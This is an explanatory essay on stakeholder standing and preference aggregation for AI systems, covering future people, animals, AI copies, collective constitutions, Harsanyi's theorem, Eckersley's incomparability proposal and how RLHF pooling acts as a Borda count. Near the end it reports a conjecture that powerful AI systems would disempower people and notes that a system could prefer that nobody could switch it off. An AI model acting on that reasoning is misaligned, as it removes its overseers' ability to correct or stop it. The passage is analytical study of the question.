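A designer who relies on present voters to care about future people could give those people enormous weight or none by choosing how to measure the voters' concern. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses, and the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm of 100 units that occurs in 50 years counts as about 2,200 units today. At zero it counts as 100, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of this variation came from how researchers questioned or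 observed people.

The alternative is to appoint someone to speak for future people. A representative could object to storing toxic waste in a leaking container, since nearly anyone would want to avoid being poisoned. She would have more trouble with a choice that changes who is born, as in Parfit's non-identity problem.

Farm animals exist now, and their behaviour gives some evidence of what they want. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that robots that learn only from people may continue the harsh treatment of animals on factory farms, or make it worse if they replace farmhands who felt some sympathy. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better without reducing the food supply, though they might conclude that they should set the animals free.

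A cow can't express an ethical view about farming, and people must make large assumptions to infer one from her behaviour. This is a good reason not to give her an ordinary vote, but it doesn't justify ignoring her pain, which researchers can study in other ways. The criteria differ on whether to count her. Freeman's phrase "group or individual" can be read to include a cow, while conventional cost-benefit analysis counts her suffering only to the extent that some person would pay to prevent it.

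### AI systems and malicious people

An AI system might itself have standing one day. Baum describes a proposal to give AI systems legal standing if they can interact in complex ways, are conscious of themselves and can pursue the good of a group. Others reply that people should never build machines that deserve standing. Counting AI systems as stakeholders would also be harder than counting animals, because owners can copy an AI system. In a town of 10,000 voters, an AI system running as 10,001 copies would have a majority if each copy could vote.

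Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude AI systems merely because they would outvote everyone else, and compares this to the white minority excluding the black majority in apartheid South Africa. Copies could instead share a vote, much as Berriaud and Wattenhofer would make similar benchmark tasks share their weight. This seems fair for voting, since an owner shouldn't gain influence just by making copies, but much less fair for welfare. If each copy could suffer, 10,001 suffering copies would be worse than one, just as one twin's pain matters no less because the other twin is also in pain.

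People with malicious preferences raise the question of whether being a person is enough to count as a stakeholder. A burglar who loses out from a better alarm is a mild example. Baum asks whether designers should exclude murderers and other dangerous people from an AI system's ethics, as some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting. Including them could corrupt the result, but excluding them would require somebody to define who is antisocial, and societies have often changed their views of who is mad or unfit.

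It is usually better to exclude a preference than the person who holds it. The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, out of social decisions while still counting the people who have them. On this approach, the burglar's wish for a weak alarm is ignored, but his pain from a broken leg counts as much as anyone else's. The evaluator still has to judge which preferences are antisocial, and can't do so from the preferences alone, since a sadist's wish may be as strong and consistent as a kind person's.

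### Whether the developer counts

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use the word "stakeholders" for everyone an AI system affects, which can include the public at large. They treat the AI system as a function that takes an input together with the preferences of n stakeholders and produces an output:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

For example, X might be a user's question, P₁ to Pₙ the stated preferences of each stakeholder, and Y the answer. If the answer is the same whatever P₁ to Pₙ are, the system ignores all its stakeholders.

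The model's broad definition excludes only the company that controls or develops the system, because that company decides what f looks like and so has a different kind of influence from everyone else. This makes sense for a theory of collective control, since a developer that both designed the procedure and voted in it would have two ways to get what it wants.

Leaving the developer out of an evaluation is harder to justify. A triage vendor has power over its product, but it may go bankrupt and its employees may lose their jobs if the hospital rejects the software. An evaluator can count those losses without giving the vendor a vote. The developer's preferences also matter even though the formula has no term for them, because they may already have shaped f, for instance if the company trained the system to keep users talking for as long as possible.

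There is another omission in the main example in *AI of the People*, a chatbot that helps secondary school pupils choose a university course. The ten stakeholders who state preferences are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions. The pupil who asks for advice supplies X, the question, but isn't one of them. She may have views that her question doesn't reveal, such as not wanting universities to influence the advice she gets about them, though perhaps Bachmann and colleagues assume that the question conveys her preferences. Zhan's list of stakeholders in a drug similarly left out the patient.

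Bachmann and colleagues accept that people whom a system affects more may deserve more weight. They want the weights to be set democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council, so the boundary problem remains. But a council that has to explain its choices in public would probably be better than a product team that doesn't.

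### Changing the population to change the result

A rule about who counts as a stakeholder can seem fair and still reward people for changing who belongs to the group. Suppose a clinic counts only its regular patients, and 60 of the 100 prefer triage system B while 40 prefer A. The clinic installs A anyway, and over the next year 30 of the patients who prefer B go elsewhere. A new survey of regular patients then finds a majority for A, 40 to 30, although no patient has changed her mind.

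Baum's later paper examines deliberate versions of this. In his starkest example, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the combined values of all living people, and another country kills everyone in the first so that only its own values remain. He also points out that past killings affect the values a system would find today. He writes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and that they would probably be a much larger share of humanity without the genocides committed against them.

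Changing people's views can have the same effect as changing which people are counted. For example, a government could force a minority to assimilate, or a designer could ask loaded questions. Baum calls any action manipulation if it changes the combined values in a way that suits the person acting. He includes teaching ethics, which he considers good, so the term isn't necessarily a criticism.

We therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and Baum argues that it can't come from the combined values, because the influence may already have changed them. If a system counts the values of all living adults, it stops counting anyone who is killed, so the objection to killing has to come from the law or from an ethical view that doesn't depend on the count. Baum suggests that a system might mainly maximise welfare and follow people's values where doing so reduces welfare only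 slightly, though he notes that people could manipulate a welfare measure too.

A better baseline helps in the milder cases. The clinic can survey everyone who was a patient before it installed A, including those who left. But no one can list the people who were never born because their ancestors were killed. Baum also says that when he wrote, few AI systems combined people's values in this way, and those were mainly for research, so the extreme cases are warnings about future systems.

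### Whom AI developers have asked

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people who decide how language models behave. The paper grew out of a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers, and its own employees had written the existing one.

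In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 American adults voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. Anthropic wanted a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. But it admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because people in a pilot without this filter were confused and submitted irrelevant statements. The filter made the answers more useful, but it also excluded people who have paid no attention to AI and may still be affected by it.

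Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements they judged hateful, irrelevant, duplicate, technically infeasible or otherwise unsuitable, which left 275. They then merged similar statements and kept those with enough support in both opinion groups that the voting software had identified. This excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that put individual liberty first. The public constitution therefore contains no guidance on questions where the two groups disagreed.

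The public constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's employees had written, and placed more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially disability. Both were test models, but according to Anthropic's March 2024 documentation for Claude 3, the company also used the research in its product, adding a principle on disability rights.

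For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

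That figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI says earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training. OpenAI also chose the prompts. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included the guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not adopt participants' wish for political content tailored to particular audiences, and it postponed a change on erotica. It explained that participants had judged single answers without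 considering wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at particular groups. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still bars campaigns from using its products to write individualised or segmented messages for distribution.

The refusal may well be right. Someone who would like a leaflet written for nurses has a stake in whether campaigns can send millions of tailored messages, but so do people who never use the product, and they may bear much of the harm. But OpenAI made that argument on their behalf rather than hearing it from them. The participants didn't vote on the final proposals either. OpenAI lists the automation and the lack of a final check with participants among the process's limitations, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something OpenAI is still investing in.

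## Combining the utilities of different stakeholders

Suppose the invented hospital decides that its patients and its nurses both count, and that nobody else does. It still has two sets of values and only one system to buy. To keep the arithmetic short, let one patient speak for all the patients and one nurse for all the nurses, with the values that followed from their own weights:

| System | Patient | Nurse | Sum | Sum with the patient's scale doubled |
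|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| B | 19 | 7 | 26 | 45 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 24 | 39 |

A has the highest sum. If the patient gave two points instead of one for each minute of waiting saved, and ten instead of five for each additional urgent case, she would make the same choices, but B would have the highest sum. The hospital gets the same totals if it keeps her original scale and counts two patients for each nurse. In general, if one of the patient's points counts as much as k of the nurse's, A has the highest sum when k is below 9/7 (about 1.29), B has it when k is above 9/7, and C never has it.

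To choose k, the hospital has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgment about whether one person gains more than another loses. If B replaces A, the patient gains seven of her points and the nurse loses nine of hers. The patient's choices show how she trades minutes against emergencies, and the nurse's show how she trades emergencies against staff time, but neither ever chooses between the patient's gain and the nurse's loss as if both were her own. Since the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary, any positive value of k is consistent with all their choices.

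Economists have long disagreed about whether comparing different people's utilities makes sense. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and that John Harsanyi argued the opposite four years later. Arrow's remark is plausible if utilities only summarize choices. But a nurse who gives her last spare blanket to a shivering patient rather than to one who is slightly cool has compared how much each would gain, and it would be strange to call that comparison meaningless. She bases it on how the patients look and what she knows about being cold.

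### A common unit

Two people can compare the lengths of their tables because they can use the same ruler. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a similar shared measure for utilities. They count a set of utilities as comparable if some change, defined without mentioning anyone's preferences, always raises everybody's utility by the same amount. In the simplest case, the change is an extra unit of some good.

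The hospital could use urgent cases caught as the common unit, because the patient and the nurse both care about them. One more case caught per 10,000 patients is worth five points to the patient and one to the nurse, so the hospital would divide the patient's values by five, which gives 2.4 for A, 3.8 for B and 3 for C. The sums are then 18.4 for A, 10.8 for B and 12 for C, and A wins easily. But this assumes that catching an emergency is worth no more to the patient, who may be the one having it, than to the nurse who treats her.

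Another possible unit is a package of one minute less waiting and 15 seconds less staff time per patient. This package is worth one point to each woman on her original scale, so using it as the unit gives the original sums. A package with only half a minute less waiting gives the sums in the last column, where B wins. All three units fit the definition. Caradonna and Raines accept that different units can lead to different rankings, and that choosing between them then takes further economic or ethical considerations. They also don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel.

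Planners most often measure losses in money, and Caradonna and Raines give an example in which this reverses a decision. Two taxes raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others. If the planner counts equal percentage changes in household consumption equally, the first tax does less damage, with a total loss of 0.65 compared with 0.88. If the planner measures losses in dollars at a fixed set of prices, the second tax looks better, with a loss of 1.31 compared with 1.55. This happens partly because the richer household spends most of its income on the good that the first tax makes more expensive, and its losses count for more in dollars.

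### The sum, the worst-off and the product

Adding is only one way to combine utilities. A second rule looks only at whoever does worst under each option, and picks the option where that person does best. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the stakeholders' gains over a baseline. With the original values, and current practice as the baseline, the three rules give these scores:

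| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Value for the worst-off | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Product | 192 | 133 | 135 |

A ranks first under all three rules, but this agreement supports A less than it seems to, because each rule depends on a feature of the numbers that may be arbitrary.

Summing the scores requires a one-point difference to mean the same for both women, but each scale can start anywhere. If the nurse adds ten points to each of her scores, all three sums rise by ten and their order stays the same.

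The worst-off rule requires utility levels to be comparable between people, since it has to identify who is worse off. Adding ten to the nurse's values changes the result to B, because the lowest values become 12 for A, 17 for B and 15 for C. The size of anyone else's gains doesn't affect the result. On the original scales, the rule would reject B even if B were worth 1,000 to the patient, as long as its value to the nurse stayed at seven.

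The product requires neither comparison. Doubling the patient's scale doubles all three products, so A still has the largest. But the product does depend on the baseline. If the hospital already uses C, replacing it with A costs the patient three points and gains the nurse seven, and replacing it with B gains the patient four and costs the nurse two. Each change leaves someone worse off, so under the usual version of the rule, which requires that nobody loses, the hospital keeps C. (Without that requirement, a system that cost each woman five points would score −5 × −5 = 25.) Avoiding interpersonal comparison this way strongly favors whatever arrangement is already in place.

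Caradonna and Raines show that the product can also be understood as a sum, because maximising the product of two gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. In their version, gains are measured from the worst possible outcome. A given percentage change in a gain counts the same whoever's gain it is. Raising the patient's gain by 25% makes up for lowering the nurse's by 20%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. On this view, the Nash rule compares people after all, using percentages of their gains as the unit.

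Another option, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities so that her worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1, then adds them up. Among the three systems, A is worst for the patient and best for the nurse, and B is the reverse, so both get a total of 1, while C gets about 0.65. If the hospital adds current practice to the list, it becomes the worst outcome for both women, and the totals become 1.63 for A, 1.44 for B and 1.35 for C. Adding an option that nobody wants has broken the tie in A's favour. The rule also treats trivial preferences like serious ones, because someone who cares only about the colour of the screen gets the same scale from 0 to 1 as someone who could die in the queue.

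### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that its impossibility result also holds for rules that use cardinal utilities, unless the utilities are comparable between people.

Arrow's independence condition makes the rule compare A and B using only their utilities, which for the patient are 12 and 19. Without interpersonal comparisons, the rule must give the same result if she changes the unit and zero of her scale, and she can turn 12 and 19 into 0 and 1, into 0 and 1,000, or into any other two numbers with the second one larger. Only the fact that she prefers B survives all these changes. Her utility for C would add information, because it stays three-sevenths of the way from her utility for A to her utility for B however she changes the scale, but independence forbids the rule from using it.

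The sum and the worst-off rule avoid the theorem's result by comparing utilities across people. The Nash rule and relative utilitarianism avoid it by using outcomes beyond the ones being ranked, which are the baseline for the Nash rule and each person's best and worst outcomes for relative utilitarianism. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on controlling systems that many people share, later economists worked out which rules each kind of interpersonal comparison makes possible.

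### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why anyone should prefer the sum to the other rules. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi argued for summing in his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

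His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of people and lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for her satisfies them too.
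3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Take any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions u₁ to uₙ that represent what is good for each person. The theorem says that there are positive weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that the overall ranking follows the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

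The hospital's numbers show how the proof works. Treat them as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with current practice at 0 for both women, and consider a lottery that yields A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.6 and current practice with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is

- for the patient, 0.3 × 12 + 0.6 × 19 = 15;
- for the nurse, 0.3 × 16 + 0.6 × 7 = 9.

These are exactly the values of C, so the lottery and C are equally good for both women. By the third condition, they must be equally good overall. Since the director's own ranking follows expected utility, it must satisfy

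W(C) = 0.3 W(A) + 0.6 W(B) + 0.1 W(current practice).

If she sets current practice at 0, A at 28 and B at 26, then C has to be 8.4 + 15.6 = 24, the plain sum of the two women's values.

The general argument has the same steps. The third condition implies that W depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions. It also mixes their values of W in those proportions, because W is an expected utility. A function with this property must be a weighted sum of the entries in the list, possibly plus a constant. If two lotteries differ for only one person, the third condition also requires the one that is better for her to rank higher, so her weight must be positive. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a self-contained proof of the weighted sum using a table of each person's utility for each option.

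The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Another director, who values A at 40 and B at 45, also satisfies all three conditions. She must value C at 0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 45 = 39, and her weights are two for the patient and one for the nurse. She would buy B and the first director would buy A, and Harsanyi's argument gives neither a reason to change her mind.

A weighted sum of utilities can be written as a plain sum if each utility function is first multiplied by its weight. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) makes this point about Harsanyi's result. The plain sum still depends on a comparison between people, which is now made in choosing the scale of each utility function.

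*Measure of Morality* (2025) makes the weights equal by adding an impartiality condition, under which swapping people's utility levels leaves an outcome equally good. For the hospital, this means that 12 for the patient and 16 for the nurse is as good as the reverse. The condition is reasonable only if 12 means the same for both of them, which is what the hospital was trying to find out. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) similarly concludes that a version of the theorem couldn't guarantee equal weights without giving the scales of people's utilities a cardinal meaning.

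Another of Harsanyi's arguments imagines an impartial observer who doesn't know who she will be. If she has an even chance of being the patient or the nurse, and the original scales are comparable, her expected utility is 14 with A, 13 with B and 12 with C. Each figure is half the sum of the two people's utilities, so the options rank in the same order as they do by sum. John Rawls thought that people choosing behind such a veil of ignorance would instead make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about the observer's attitude to risk, but on either view she has to compare being this patient with being this nurse.

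### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Utilitarians say that overall good is the sum of people's welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These represent how lotteries rank for a person, and they might not be proportional to her welfare.

Suppose welfare has a scale of its own and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of her welfare. A sure welfare of 36 then has utility 6, and an even chance of 100 or 0 has expected utility 5, so the sure 36 is better for her. Now suppose two people could either have a welfare of 36 each, or have 100 and 0. Their utilities add up to 12 in the equal outcome and 10 in the unequal one, although the equal outcome has less total welfare, 72 rather than 100. On the welfare scale, adding up utilities therefore gives priority to people who are worse off,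 which many utilitarians would reject.

In a passage that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi replied that Sen would have people choose as utilitarians do but describe their choices in other terms, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This reply doesn't answer the objection if there really is a separate scale of welfare.

Greaves gives a better reply. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement in a person's life to be twice as large as another. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. If "welfare" was similarly unsettled, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because there was no established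 quantity that his definition could misrepresent.

A critic could try to specify the separate scale, and Greaves considers two ways to do so: counting the distinguishable states of happiness between two experiences, or measuring whatever in the brain makes people happy. She thinks the assumptions behind the first may be highly doubtful, and the second depends on facts about the brain that she thinks are unsettled. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a different defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that Broome and Risse identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still doesn't accept their defence as an adequate justification.

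The dispute changes little for a hospital director who accepts the three conditions, because she will rank the systems the same way whatever she calls the numbers. It matters more if someone cites the theorem to show that equality has no importance. In the square-root example, the utilities already include a concern for the worse-off. Greaves also agrees with a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

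### Fairness and coin tosses

Another objection targets the first condition. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, questions whether society's ranking should follow expected utility. Suppose two patients, Ann and Ben, have equal claims to one bed. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them and missing out is worth 0. With equal weights, giving the bed to Ann scores 1, giving it to Ben scores 1, and tossing a coin scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The theorem therefore ranks the coin toss no higher than giving the bed to Ann, but most people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

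One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and if fair treatment is worth 0.1 to the loser, the toss scores 1.1. But redescribing outcomes can make almost any preference consistent with expected utility, so the first condition no longer rules out much. With outcomes described this way, the theorem also requires a ranking of a lottery in which "Ben loses a fair toss" is certain, even though a toss that Ben is certain to lose isn't fair.

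Someone could also reply that fairness is a duty of the hospital and doesn't make the outcome better. The hospital could rank outcomes by the sum of utilities and toss a coin when they tie. This works if the bed is worth the same to Ann and Ben. But if it is worth 1 to Ann and 0.99 to Ben, the sum is higher if Ann gets the bed, so the hospital would give it to her without a coin toss. Many people would still want the hospital to toss a coin.

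The third condition is also more contestable than it looks. A coin toss between A and B is worth 15.5 to the patient and 11.5 to the nurse, while C is worth 15 and 9. Both women do better with the toss, so the condition requires the hospital to prefer it to C. (This is also why no weights can make C the best option.) But once the coin has landed, either the patient or the nurse is worse off than she would have been with C. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject this kind of condition, because it depends only on people's prospects and not on how things turn out for them. She also cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who object that people may rank lotteries by their factual beliefs, which don't deserve the same deference as their tastes. If patients and nurses both favoured a system only because each group had misread the trial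 results, their agreement would be a poor reason to buy it.

### Objectives that leave some questions open

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. When a decision affects who exists, some conflicts remain whatever weights are chosen. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley concludes from these conflicts that high-stakes AI systems should not have utility functions in the strict sense.

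One of the results he uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Consider four populations, with invented numbers for each person's lifetime welfare, where 100 is an excellent life and 1 is barely worth living:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million people at 101, and another 999 million at 1 |
| R | 1,000 million people at 2 |
| S | 1,000 million people at 3 |

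Q seems at least as good as P, since everyone in P gains and the additional people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q, because it replaces great inequality with equality and most people gain. S is better than R, since it has the same number of people and all of them are better off. Yet many people think that P is at least as good as S, because a vast number of barely worthwhile lives doesn't make up for losing the excellent ones. These four judgments form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy them all. The conflict arises even though the argument assumes that all welfare levels can be compared between people.

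Some philosophers give up one of the judgments, usually the last. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. He proposes that the system's objective leave some comparisons open, either by treating certain pairs of outcomes as incomparable or by attaching a probability to each claim that one outcome is better than another.

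He proves that if the system treats pairs as incomparable, at least two of the four comparisons must be undecided. It can't leave only P and S undecided, because the other three judgments imply that S is better than P. He also proves that if the system uses probabilities instead, at least one of the four judgments must have a probability of at least 1/4 of being violated. Every possible ranking violates at least one judgment, so the four probabilities must add up to at least 1. For a circle with n + 1 steps, the lower bound is 1/(n + 1).

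The same approach suits a hospital that can't justify a precise exchange rate between patients and nurses. Suppose the director thinks that k, the number of nurse's points that equal one patient's point, is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. C is then worse than B at every rate, so she can drop it. B beats A when k is above 9/7, which is about 71% likely. For such cases, Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise asking a human supervisor. B leads by 43 percentage points, so the director would buy B if someone set the required margin at 40 points, but ask for help if they set it at 50.

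With this approach, the system sometimes can't decide. Eckersley lists possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, and treating the undecided options as equally good. He admits that none is ideal. Asking the director is sensible when the hospital is buying software, but much less so when the software has to sort a full waiting room at three in the morning. Doing nothing leaves patients in the order they arrived, which also favours some over others. Treating the undecided options as equally good brings back the circle, because it restores a complete ranking.

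Choosing at random can lead to a worse outcome over several decisions. Suppose a vendor offers A+, a version of A that saves one more minute, and the system can't rank B against either version. It might switch from A+ to B and later from B to A, which it ranks below A+. It can avoid this by recording which options it has turned down, but its choice between A and B will then depend on its earlier choices.

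Eckersley's recommendation is also broader than his main evidence. When the same patients exist under every option, Harsanyi's theorem describes complete rankings that satisfy all three of its conditions, so a triage system doesn't face Arrhenius's circle. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fairness in automated decisions. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every important decision involves such a conflict. Utilities can also still be added when some comparisons are left open. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations* derives a sum of utilities for finite groups without assuming that every pair of options is comparable, although each utility may then be more complicated than a single number.

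He also conjectures that powerful AI systems with fully certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower people and other agents, while systems with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either half. The second is doubtful, since a system could be unsure how to rank two hospital budgets and still be sure it would do better on any ranking if nobody could switch it off.

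### Combining people and combining moral theories

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote about standing.) Moral aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as its effects on different people, into an evaluation. Social aggregation combines different people's preferences or judgments about what to do. Baum and Slavkovik argue that designers confuse the two if they let a vote settle what is right when stakeholders disagree.

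The main example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. Weighing the dignity of the woman who was that child against the photograph's historical importance is moral aggregation. Polling users on whether to remove it is social aggregation, and they could vote either way without considering her dignity. Adding up the welfare of patients and nurses is also moral aggregation, even though it involves several people, whereas asking them to vote on a system is social aggregation.

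A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. One method that Baum and Slavkovik describe is to take an average of the theories' values for an option, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose the director is 60% confident in the sum and 40% confident in the worst-off rule, and that she thinks the patient's doubled scale is the right one. The sum then gives A 40 and B 45, and the worst-off rule gives A 16 and B 7. The averages are

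- for A, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 16 = 30.4;
- for B, 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 7 = 29.8.

A wins, although the theory she thinks more likely favours B. But if 100 people voted, 60 according to the sum and 40 according to the worst-off rule, B would win.

Averaging theories also brings back the problem of units. Halving all the worst-off rule's values doesn't change which systems it recommends, but it changes the averages to 27.2 for A and 28.4 for B, so B now wins. Comparing how much is at stake according to two theories is at least as hard as comparing two people's gains, and there are no physical signs, such as a patient's shivering, to help.

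Baum and Slavkovik agree with Seth Baum that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by following people's views, and add that social aggregation often makes those decisions harder to see. They don't reject social aggregation for this reason, but they want the assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge where people can't agree on moral principles.

They also think that some decisions shouldn't be made by any collective rule. A person who objects to nudity may want her own phone to block it, and a policy based on millions of other users' views would override her for no good reason. Sen showed that giving individuals this authority can conflict with other reasonable conditions on a collective choice, so it can't be unlimited. But even if a hospital has carefully settled how to weigh patients against nurses when it buys software, it would be wrong to use that weighting to decide whether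 a patient must accept an operation she has refused.

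## How AI systems trained on preferences settle disagreement between people

The people who rate answers to train a chatbot disagree with each other. The usual training method has no step at which anyone decides how much each person's view should count, so the weighting follows from the method's mathematics. A hospital director who buys triage software faces a similar conflict, but she knows that she is weighing patients' interests against nurses'.

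In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually turn raters' comparisons into a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers X is

P(X over Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two responses have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. They then train the chatbot on these scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena also uses the Bradley–Terry model, fitting a single score for each AI model to the votes of many users.

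Fitting one score to raters' choices makes sense if the raters all want the same thing and differ only because they sometimes make mistakes. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that raters may hold conflicting views about what a good answer is. Fitting one score then combines their preferences, even if the developers think of it as statistics. An and Du (2026) make a more general claim in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function, the formula for how badly a model fits its data, acts as an implicit aggregation rule.

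### One hundred raters and two answers

Suppose 60 raters prefer answer X by 1 unit of utility and 40 prefer answer Y by 3 units. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities. The chance that a randomly chosen rater picks X is

0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−3) ≈ 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 46%.

Y therefore gets the higher score. It also has the higher sum of utilities, since its supporters gain 120 units from it and the supporters of X lose only 60. Now triple every difference, so that 60 raters prefer X by 3 and 40 prefer Y by 9. The chance becomes

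0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−9) ≈ 57%,

and X wins, although the sum of utilities still favours Y by two to one.

Tripling everyone's utilities would normally change nothing, because the unit is arbitrary. Here the unit is fixed, because a difference of 1 means that a rater picks her preferred answer 73% of the time. Raters with tripled utilities may care more, or they may care as much as before but read the answers more carefully. A company could therefore switch its chatbot from Y to X just by hiring more attentive raters. When raters make many mistakes, those with stronger preferences make fewer, so the pooled figure roughly follows the sum of utilities. When raters make almost no mistakes, each one counts equally and the pooled figure follows the majority.

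A developer also cannot work out the sum from the pooled figure. X would also win about 57% of comparisons if all 100 raters preferred it by 0.29 units, in which case X would be better for everyone. The two populations produce the same data, but Y has the higher sum in one and X in the other. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the curve relating utility differences to choices is not a straight line.

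The training that follows can turn a narrow lead into near-certainty. If the original chatbot gives X and Y equally often, training with a strength of 1 makes it give X 57% of the time. With a strength of 10, the odds become e^(10 × 0.29), or about 18 to 1, and the chatbot gives X about 95% of the time.

### A hidden Borda count

With more than two answers, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

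At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest actual win rate must also have the highest score.

Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A, all without mistakes. A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its average win rate is 55%. B wins 45% of the time against A and 100% against C, so it averages 72.5% and gets the highest score. That may be a good result, because B is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours such compromises, and that critics think it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

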